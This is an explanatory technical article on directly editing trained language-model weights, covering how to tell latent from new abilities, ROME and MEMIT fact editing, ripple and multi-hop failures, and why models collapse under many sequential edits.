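# How much capability can be gained by directly editing a trained network's weights

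## What is a weight edit, and what counts as a gain in capability?

Weight editing means changing the numbers inside a trained neural network directly, without repeating the training that produced them. Researchers use it to correct wrong facts in language models, and some have tried it on arithmetic, reasoning and whole algorithms. The central question is whether an edit can make a model much more capable or only make small corrections. Published results seem to support both answers, largely because a higher test score can have several unrelated causes.

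The question matters for any AI system that might improve itself, since such a system would have to choose between editing its weights and retraining, which takes far more data and computing. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes an early example in which a small language model alternates between proposing edits to its own weights and solving problems with the edited weights, so each edit it keeps also changes how it proposes the next. If edits only bring out abilities the model already learned in training, this process will stop producing gains once it has brought them all out.

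### Weights, layers and training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training determines their values. They are arranged in matrices, which are tables of numbers. A matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns turns a list of *k* numbers into a list of *d* numbers. Many experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba with about 7.6 billion weights.

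Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a first matrix assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the layers that follow as adding to a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer multiplies the stream by its own matrices, computes an output from the result and adds that output to the stream. A last matrix converts the final state of the stream into a score for every possible next token.

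Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can pick up content from an earlier noun. The layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons process each token's vector separately. An edit can change any of the weight matrices in either part. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an edit early in the network can affect every layer after it.

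Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across vast amounts of text. For each weight, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering the weight slightly would reduce the error, and then moves the weight slightly that way. It repeats this a huge number of times. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller dataset. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Full retraining discards the old weights and starts from random ones.

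Fine-tuning need not adjust each weight separately. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W′ = W + AB*

Here *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is small. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and *r* is 1, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A weight edit is a change to a trained network's weights that someone computes, writes or searches for directly, without a long training run. The boundary isn't sharp, because a short fine-tuning run can use less compute than an elaborate search. Experiments with very small adapters count as training, but they provide evidence about how little has to change for a network to gain capability.

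### Size, origin and effect of a change

The number of weights that change is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate every matrix that interacts with the residual stream, which would change nearly all the weights, without changing the model's behaviour. A small edit can also change behaviour a lot. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Takehi and colleagues had a language model rewrite 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B (0.016%). Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

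An edit can change far more weights than the number of values trained. The adapter described above has 8,192 trained numbers, but adding *AB* to *W* can alter all 16.8 million entries. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers and used fixed matrices to spread their effect across whole weight matrices of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model then reached 91% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

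How someone found the change is a separate matter. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) surveys several routes:

- **By formula.** Meng and colleagues compute an update for a given fact from statistics they collect while the model runs, although a small gradient calculation sets the target.
- **By design.** Lindner and colleagues compile transformer weights without training them, so that the mechanism is known in advance.
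- **By gradient.** LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning work this way.

Another way to edit weights is to search for better ones, and the simplest version of this works surprisingly well. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, make thousands of copies of a pretrained model, add random noise to each copy's weights, test the copies on sample problems and keep the best.

How an edit was found affects what its success shows. A designed edit that works is evidence that the designer understood the mechanism, whereas a successful search shows only that the search could reach better weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* raises this doubt about edits that language models write, since a better benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding. The loop in *Self-WSP* keeps an edit only when the edited copy solves enough additional practice questions,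 so it too is partly a search, even if the model chooses its proposals well.

An edit's effect on behaviour has to be measured separately, and the right measurements depend on the edit's purpose. Knowledge editing aims to change particular facts and leave everything else alone. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) represents such an edit as replacing the triple (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii) with (Barack Obama, born in, Kenya). *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) lists three requirements: the model gives the new answer (efficacy), unrelated knowledge and skills survive (locality), and the new fact carries over to unfamiliar and more complex tasks (generalisation). A good edit by these standards changes very little, so its success provides almost no evidence about whether editing can raise capability.

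### Latent and new ability

A latent ability is a skill that the unedited model can already show with better prompting, worked examples or more attempts. A new ability is one that it does not show even with such help. To tell whether an edit added a new ability, researchers can measure how well the unedited model performs with this help. The test is valid only if the help does not contain the answers.

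For repeated attempts the standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per try will probably seem unable to solve it if tested once, but it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. A change that made its first attempt reliable would look like a large gain in capability, even though the model could already produce the solution.

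Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure on models that RL had improved in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. This suggests that RL had mostly helped the models find, in fewer attempts, solutions they could already produce. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found the same pattern in individual problems. They picked out 29 GSM8K problems that a small model answered wrongly before RL and correctly after it, and the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

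The test can also give the opposite result. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a new programming notation for a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots and generated new puzzles, so that pretraining could not have covered them. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 0% in 128 attempts. Sun and colleagues first rewarded it for each test case its programs passed, then only for complete solutions. After some 450 further steps with almost no success, performance rose abruptly, and the trained model solved 100%. Although they used training rather than editing, the result shows that an existing network can gain a new ability without full retraining.

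Either verdict can be wrong. A model with a 2% chance of success per try will fail all 128 tries about one time in 13, so failure on a single problem is weak evidence that an ability is missing. Failure across a whole family of puzzles is much stronger evidence. Success can also mislead, because a model may guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest GSM8K questions that the original model had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. They also left worked examples out of the prompts, so their results may understate what the original models could do with them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that pass@k also depends on the sampling settings and the size of the model. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the original 7-billion-weight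 model caught up with its RL-trained version, but the 32-billion-weight one never did.

It may be better to treat latency as a matter of degree. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how many bits of program, including any prompt, data or adapter, one must add to a model's weights *θ* before it reaches a score *δ* on a task *T*:

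*C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ when given θ*

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, so the experiments give upper limits. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. No program tried on Olmo3-7B with random weights got past 1.1%. SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion weights, falls in between. Its score stopped rising only when the additions reached about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model itself, so calling an ability "latent" when it takes this much added information to unlock uses the word very loosely.

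### Narrow and general gains

A gain can be new but narrow. A narrow gain improves performance on one task or a few closely related ones, while a general gain improves performance across unrelated tasks, including tasks that weren't used to choose the edit. When people call a model "much more capable", they usually mean that it has improved in this general way.

Gan and Isola tested whether random weight changes that help on one task also help on others. They made 500 random changes to each model's weights and ranked the resulting copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. They then averaged the correlation between the rankings for each pair of tasks and subtracted it from 1. The result is near 0 when the same copies do best on every task and near 1 when the rankings are unrelated. This value rose with model size. The random edits had produced specialists,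 since the changes that most improved performance on one task tended to reduce it on others.

Sun and colleagues used programs that simulate bouncing balls to study how far trained skills carry over to new problems. Models did well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of practised skills, but poorly on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution. In Takehi and colleagues' experiment, instruction-following improved along with mathematics. This could be a sign of a broader gain, but it could also explain part of the gain in mathematics, since a model that follows instructions better is more likely to give its answer in the form the grader expects.

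### One score, three causes

A hypothetical model takes a 100-question mathematics test and scores 40. The automatic grader accepts only a number on a final line that begins "Answer:". Three successive edits raise the model's score to 85.

| Edit | Score | Unedited model with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model finish with an "Answer:" line | 40 → 60 | Solves all 20 questions once the prompt shows the format | Latent ability, now reliable |
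| Stores the passenger capacity of a certain ferry | 60 → 70 | Solves all 10 questions once the prompt states the capacity | Missing fact, existing skill |
| Installs a procedure for the greatest common divisor of two 20-digit numbers | 70 → 85 | Fails all 15 questions in 1,000 attempts each, even with the procedure explained and worked examples | New ability |

All three edits might alter the same number of weights, and a reader could not tell them apart from the score alone. The format edit added no mathematical ability. The ferry edit is a useful patch, but the model could already do the arithmetic. Only the divisor edit let the model do something it could not do before, and even that gain is narrow unless it also helps with tasks such as fractions or programming.

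Real results also mix format fixes with corrected answers. Gan and Isola combined the votes of 50 randomly altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and reached 86.7% on GSM8K. Of the 1,319 test questions, 19.0% were gains only from fixing the format, and 12.3% were wrong answers that became correct. Those corrections don't yet show new ability, because they were measured against a single answer from the unedited model rather than its best answer in many attempts.

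Du and colleagues separated format from reasoning by grading each answer twice, once strictly and once ignoring format. Without RL, they strengthened a few internal signals that RL usually amplifies. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, while accuracy ignoring format changed only modestly. A further 2,000 steps of RL improved the mathematics itself, raising accuracy ignoring format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

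The size of a gain also depends on the starting score. Morris and colleagues give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a GSM8K baseline of 76% in one comparison and 88.2% in another, where they took the baseline from a different group's evaluation. Training thirteen parameters adds 15 points to the lower baseline and less than 4 to the higher one.

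## How does an edit that changes one fact work?

The ferry edit in the last example stored one number that the model lacked. Researchers make such edits with methods like ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single matrix in one MLP. ROME treats the MLP as a memory in which an input pattern is the key and the layer returns the matching value.

### An MLP as a memory

An MLP has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function *f* between them. For an input vector *x* it computes

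*MLP(x) = W f(W_in x)*

*W_in* produces one activation for each neuron, and *W* turns the activations into the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treated each neuron as a memory cell. The researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron. One neuron responded to passages that end partway through a time range, and another to passages about television shows.

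But a single neuron rarely holds a whole fact. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it. ROME therefore works with the whole matrix *W*. The full list of activations is the key *k*, and the product *Wk* is the value. One matrix can hold many such pairs as long as their keys differ enough.

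### Finding a place to edit

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME and causal tracing, a way of finding which internal vectors matter when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every internal vector. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one recorded vector, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

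Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the correct word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues had to restore ten neighbouring layers at once to see this difference, because restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect. The method can therefore narrow the effect to a region of the network but not to a single layer.

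### Writing the new fact

Suppose the edit should make the model output "Paris" as the Space Needle's location. To get the key, ROME runs the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by "Space Needle", reads the activations at the last token of the name, and averages them. Averaging makes the key depend less on the text before the name.

To find the value, ROME replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector, then adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. A second term in the objective penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the Space Needle as a tower. This step produces a target vector, *v\**, without changing any weights.

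The last step changes *W* so that the key produces the target. If the columns of *K* are the keys already in use and the columns of *V* are their values, ROME looks for the matrix *W′* that keeps *W′K* as close as possible to *V* while making *W′k* exactly equal to *v\**. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and its solution is *W′ = W + ΔW*, where

*ΔW = (v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*

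- *W* is the MLP's second matrix before the edit.
- *k* is the key for the subject, written as a column.
- *v\** is the output that yields the new answer, so *v\* − Wk* is the gap between the desired output and the present one.
- *C = KKᵀ* describes which activations tend to occur together. Nobody has a list of the keys that pretraining stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text.
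- *C⁻¹* is the inverse of *C*, and *ᵀ* turns a column into a row.

The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the edited matrix maps *k* to exactly *v\**. The numerator multiplies a column by a row, so the change has rank one, like a LoRA with *r* = 1. The method is named after this rank-one change.

The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key *q*, the output changes by

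*ΔW q = (v\* − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*

For example, let *W* and *C* both be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, so every key at first returns itself. Let *k* = (1, 0) and *v\** = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
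| (0.8, 0.6), large overlap | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The edited key now gives the new value, and a key at a right angle to it still gives its old value. The edit does more damage to facts whose keys overlap more with the edited key. For example, the key (0.8, 0.6) belongs to another fact and overlaps with the edited key by 0.8, so its value shifts by 0.8 of the change.

*C* is meant to limit this damage, but it can only shift it from some keys to others. If nearly all the stored keys lay along (0.8, 0.6), the formula would barely change the outputs for those keys, but the output for (0, 1) would go from (0, 1) to about (1.33, −0.33). In effect, ROME protects the keys that are common in ordinary text by letting the outputs for rare ones change more.

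An error in the denominator can wreck a model. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied single ROME edits that did this. The official code used the averaged key in one part of the denominator and the key for the bare name in another. When the subject was the first token of the prompt, these keys differed so much that the denominator in GPT-2 XL averaged 0.04 instead of the usual 9.60, which made the weight change enormous. The model's perplexity, which rises as it gets worse at predicting text, went from 69 to as much as 26,085. Using the averaged key throughout kept perplexity below 71, but the new fact then took hold in only 5% of these cases. That rate rose when Yang and colleagues also put random text in front of the test prompts.

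### How well the edit works on direct questions

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements to which an unedited model should assign low probability, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, down slightly from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements also made the new answer more probable in 100% of cases, but the true answer for similar subjects then remained more probable in only 40.4%. These measures are lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than the true one, and the model might still write something else.

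Edits also worked best at the middle layers that causal tracing had picked out, which Meng and colleagues took as evidence that those layers store the facts. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the old fact was in the edited layer, because the formula can make any key produce any value, whatever *W* contained before, and gradient descent finds a value that steers the rest of the network to the new answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines this directly, and its subtitle refers to "surprising differences" between where tracing locates facts and what editing can change. ROME is usually applied with little regard for where a particular fact lies. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layer 6 for every fact, a layer chosen from averaged traces.

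### Many facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT, which solves for all the new facts together:

*ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹*

Here each column of *K₁* is the key of one new fact, and the matching column of *R* is the gap between its desired output and its current one. *C₀* has the same role as *C*, but includes a constant factor that sets how strongly to protect old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new value to be matched exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the error, so its result is a compromise between new facts and old ones. Using the numbers from the small example, with *C₀* equal to the identity, MEMIT would give (0.5, 0.5) for the edited key, halfway between the old output and the desired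 one.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies one sixth of the difference between that vector and the current one, layer 4 supplies one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each step, because changing one layer alters the inputs of every later layer.

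After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% with reworded prompts. The score for similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, no better than choosing between the two answers at random. Such damage accumulates in the edited matrix. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated ROME edits to GPT-2 XL increased the sum of the absolute values of the matrix's entries by 317%.

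### Whether other knowledge follows

If Lionel Messi changes teams, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test whether an edited model also updates such related facts. Some questions require logic (if Prince has a new sibling, that person must also have Prince as a sibling), and some use another name for the same subject. Others combine the edited fact with a second one, such as the new sibling's profession. The benchmark also checks that Prince's existing siblings and his mother stay the same.

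Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the other criteria. They did better on larger models. Edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors, perhaps because more facts depend on those subjects. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that models do worst on the questions that combine two facts.

The gap shows most clearly in *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark made entirely of such questions. Each question is based on a chain of two to four facts from the database Wikidata, all of which GPT-J could recall. In one chain, the creator of the film WALL-E worked for Pixar, which has its headquarters in Emeryville. Two edits made James Watt the creator of WALL-E and moved the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The edited model should now answer "Beijing" when asked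 which city is home to the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator. Zhong and colleagues wrote three versions of each question and counted it as solved if the model got any of them right.

| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Chain questions answered | Chain questions, reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
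| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before editing, GPT-J failed about 60% of the questions that required combining facts, even though it could recall every fact needed. After MEMIT edits, it could recall every fact in 91.3% of the chains of facts but answered only 7.0% of the questions correctly.

ROME's procedure suggests an explanation, because it attaches the new fact to the activations that appear when the subject's name is in the text. The question about WALL-E never mentions the University of Glasgow, so the model has to reach the edited fact through an intermediate result, which may form at a different token or in a later layer than the one ROME edited. Writing out the reasoning puts the missing name into the text, and this helped ROME more than it helped the unedited model. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore separately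 tests 240 questions that need the edited fact first and 359 that need it second.

*STEAM* (2025) tracks how probable the answer is after each layer of an edited model. The probability climbs gradually for facts learned in pretraining, but for edited facts it jumps from the middle layers onward, as if the edit had installed a shortcut to one word.

Direct edits still have this problem in newer work. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) again finds high success on the edited facts and much lower accuracy on multi-step questions, with a wider gap in smaller models. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) attributes the problem to treating each fact as an isolated unit in particular MLP layers. It reports substantially better multi-step answers from a method that identifies the parts of the network involved in the reasoning and then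 adapts them.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) compares edited models with trained ones on tasks that use the new knowledge, such as counting, sorting and subtraction. When the model did not write out its reasoning, ROME averaged 27.5, MEMIT 26.1 and AlphaEdit, a later related method, 43.2. Training on multi-step questions about the new knowledge reached 77.9. Standard supervised fine-tuning reached only 29.7, so the gain probably came from practice in using the facts rather than from training as such.

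### Facts in reverse

An edit that makes a model continue "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" does not change its answer to "Which famous tower is in Paris?" The formula predicts this, because there is no particular reason to expect the key for "Space Needle" to overlap with the key for "Paris". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME needs a separate edit for each direction. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested a range of editing methods and found that most have serious deficiencies in the reverse direction.

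Training has a similar weakness. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) shows that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". But models seem to store many of their ordinary facts in both directions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When the 13 models in the comparison chose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine models scored higher on them.

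*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that in diffusion language models, too, an edit fitted to one key can fail when the question comes from the other side of the statement. This can happen even though these models fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one, which ought to make the two directions more alike. The paper's remedy is to write the fact under keys from both sides.

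### What kind of gain a changed fact is

An edited fact gives the model new information to use with skills it already has. Cohen and colleagues got their best results by leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, stores the edited facts as text outside the model and has the model check each step of its answer against them. It beat the weight-editing methods by a large margin. An unedited model that reads a fact in its prompt therefore reasons with it better than a model that has the same fact written into its weights. Editing the weights removes the need to supply the fact each time, but it doesn't improve the model's reasoning skills.

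The gain is therefore limited to questions that depend on the edited fact, and mostly to those that name its subject and ask directly for the new answer. Ten thousand edits can correct ten thousand such answers, which is useful when a model is out of date, but they do not give the model a general procedure. A method for finding greatest common divisors, for example, has to work on numbers that nobody stored in advance, and there are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers. Meng and colleagues state that MEMIT does not cover mathematical or procedural knowledge, or spatial or temporal reasoning.

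This limit comes from what fact editors write into the weights, and a rank-one change could in principle do more. ROME uses a key that is as specific as possible to one subject, because overlap with other keys causes damage. If the key were an activation pattern common to most mathematics problems, an edit of the same size would affect the model's work on all of those problems, and could make it better or worse.

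## Why do models degrade after many edits, and has that been solved?

MEMIT can write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one calculation, but keeping a model up to date means editing it again each time something changes. With early methods, this sequential editing gradually erased earlier edits and could then cause collapse, a loss of the model's general ability. Newer methods have mostly avoided this in published tests, although researchers tested general ability over far fewer edits than they tested facts.

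### The first reports of collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (January 2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. They drew four random sets of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and never edited the same subject twice. As they went, they checked whether new edits worked, how many earlier edits survived, and how well the model did on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests such as judging whether a review is positive.

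With ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, but the model gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at the GLUE tasks. Then a single edit made it lose almost all the earlier edits and fail the GLUE tasks, and new edits soon stopped working. This happened after about 100 edits in some runs and about 1,000 in others. With MEMIT, the model lost roughly a third as many facts, and GPT-J broke down suddenly after about 1,400 edits.

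That is far fewer than the 10,000 facts MEMIT can write at once. A likely reason the order matters is that *C₀* in its formula protects associations from pretraining but not facts written in earlier batches.

A month later, in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched for single edits that do this kind of damage. They applied CounterFact edits to fresh copies of three models and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. ROME collapsed GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama2-7b in 21. CounterFact has 21,919 statements, so even GPT-J's 85 cases were only about 1 edit in 250.

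Yang and colleagues then applied the 107 distinct hard cases one after another, using ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning with a limit on the weight change, and MEND. MEND uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs another network's weights or changes to them. The model collapsed within 60 edits in all but two combinations of method and model. MEMIT left GPT-2 XL intact, but only 23 of the 107 edits took hold. Fine-tuning didn't collapse GPT-J, but it raised the model's perplexity from 50 to 269.

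After 107 edits to ordinary facts, ROME had raised Llama2-7b's perplexity only from 37.3 to 37.5, while MEMIT had raised it to 99.8. The figure of 60 edits therefore applies to facts chosen because they were difficult.

### Why edits damage a model

One cause was the bug in ROME's official code, which mixed two keys for the same fact. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the sudden breakdowns to this mismatch and tried two corrections: r-ROME, which uses the averaged key throughout, and p-ROME, which uses the key from the plain prompt throughout. They then made 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in sequence.

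| Method | New answer more probable | Same, with reworded prompt | True answer more probable for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| r-ROME | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |
| p-ROME | 99.9% | 94.1% | 52.6% |

r-ROME removed the sudden collapse but still damaged other facts. When it made the same 5,000 edits separately, each to a fresh copy of GPT-J, the true answer for similar subjects remained more probable in 80.6% of cases. In sequence this fell to 59.5%, not far above the 50% that random choice would give. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines at scale.

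This slower decline comes from edits accumulating. In the January 2024 experiments, Gupta and colleagues took the edit that had broken an edited model and applied it to a fresh one. With ROME, that edit broke the fresh model too, as one would expect from a bug. With MEMIT, it did not, so the earlier edits must have weakened the model.

The size of the weight change is one thing that accumulates. Gupta and colleagues found that the edited layers moved steadily away from their original weights until the breakdown, when the distance jumped. Xu and colleagues, who measured the 317% growth under ROME, measured 61% under MEMIT. Fine-tuning changed the same measure by at most 0.27% in the layers they examined. Training fitted each layer to the outputs of the layers before it, so later layers may not work properly with the outputs of a heavily edited one. Size is only a rough warning sign, because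 a large change to the weights can leave behaviour intact.

Overlapping keys are a second source of accumulated damage. How much damage builds up depends on whether successive edits shift an output in the same direction. Suppose each edit moves an unrelated output by 1% of its length. If the shifts point in independent random directions, the total grows with the square root of the number of edits, so 10,000 edits move the output by about its own length. If the shifts all point the same way, 10,000 edits move it by 100 times its length.

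To compare two edits, write each rank-one change as *ΔW = u pᵀ*, where *u* is the direction in which the output moves and *p* determines which inputs are affected. Multiplying the matching entries of the two changes and adding up the results gives

*⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = (u₁ · u₂)(p₁ · p₂)*

When this is zero, the changes are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). An editor can bring it close to zero by separating either the inputs that the edits respond to or the directions in which they move the output.

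The accumulated changes also alter the model's internal representations. Xu and colleagues ran 200 prompts from an ordinary language task through GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B before and after editing, and recorded the vectors the edited layer produced. In a two-dimensional plot, a straight line separated most of the vectors recorded after editing from those recorded before. Setting some columns of the weight change to zero brought the two groups closer together. Their method, Editing Anchor Compression, therefore writes each fact into only the most important dimensions of the value vector. They report that it preserves over 70% of general ability.

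### Protecting stored knowledge by projection

AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, works on the input side. It multiplies each weight change by a projection matrix *P*, chosen so that *Pk* = 0 for every key *k* it wants to protect. The output for such a key then can't change:

*(W + ΔW P)k = Wk*

Suppose the protected key is (0, 1). *P* then keeps the first number of any key and discards the second. To edit the key (0.8, 0.6), the editor can use only the 0.8, so it must make the change 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as strong. The output for (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for the unprotected key (1, 0) moves by 1.25 times the intended change.

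Each protected key in a new direction leaves fewer directions available for edits. In two dimensions, protecting a second key in a different direction would leave none. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but ordinary text produces far more keys than that, so a practical version has to treat directions that text rarely uses as available. A long series of edits has to share those directions.

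*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEdit on sequences of 17,000 to 20,000 edits, in batches of 100. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 86.1% on new answers in ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, but only 6.4% in FEVER, where the model judges whether claims are true. On Mistral-7B, it scored 0% on all four datasets tested. These runs used the settings from the AlphaEdit paper, so more tuning might have improved the results.

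### Normalising the updates

UltraEdit, RLEdit and StableEdit work mainly on the output side. They share a step that Ma and colleagues call lifelong normalisation. UltraEdit, the simplest of the three, handles a batch of new facts as follows:

1. It runs the model on each fact and records the input *h* to the edited matrix and the gradient *v*, which shows how the matrix's output should change.
2. It subtracts the running mean *m* of all the gradients so far and divides by their running standard deviation *σ*, giving *ṽ = (v − m)/σ*.
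3. It finds a weight change that moves the outputs against these normalised gradients while keeping the change small. Statisticians call this ridge regression.

The solution to the last step is

*ΔW = V Hᵀ (H Hᵀ + λI)⁻¹*

The columns of *H* are the recorded inputs, and each column of *V* is *−ṽ* multiplied by a scaling factor. *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* sets the penalty on large changes. The formula has the same form as MEMIT's, with *λI* in place of *C₀*. UltraEdit therefore needs no sample of Wikipedia text, but it penalizes changes equally in all directions, so common keys get no special protection.

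Subtracting the mean removes whatever all the edits have in common. Suppose two edits have gradients (6, 0) and (5, 1), and the running mean is (5, 0). The gradients point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. After subtraction they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. Without this step, thousands of edits would keep pushing the outputs in the same direction.

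RLEdit passes the normalised vectors through a hypernetwork before the regression, and trains the hypernetwork by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of edits. StableEdit, which Ma and colleagues built from UltraEdit, also removes correlations between the entries of the gradient. It starts with 2,000 to 20,000 warm-up edits to estimate the statistics. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, StableEdit takes about 0.10 seconds per edit, compared with 6.02 seconds for AlphaEdit.

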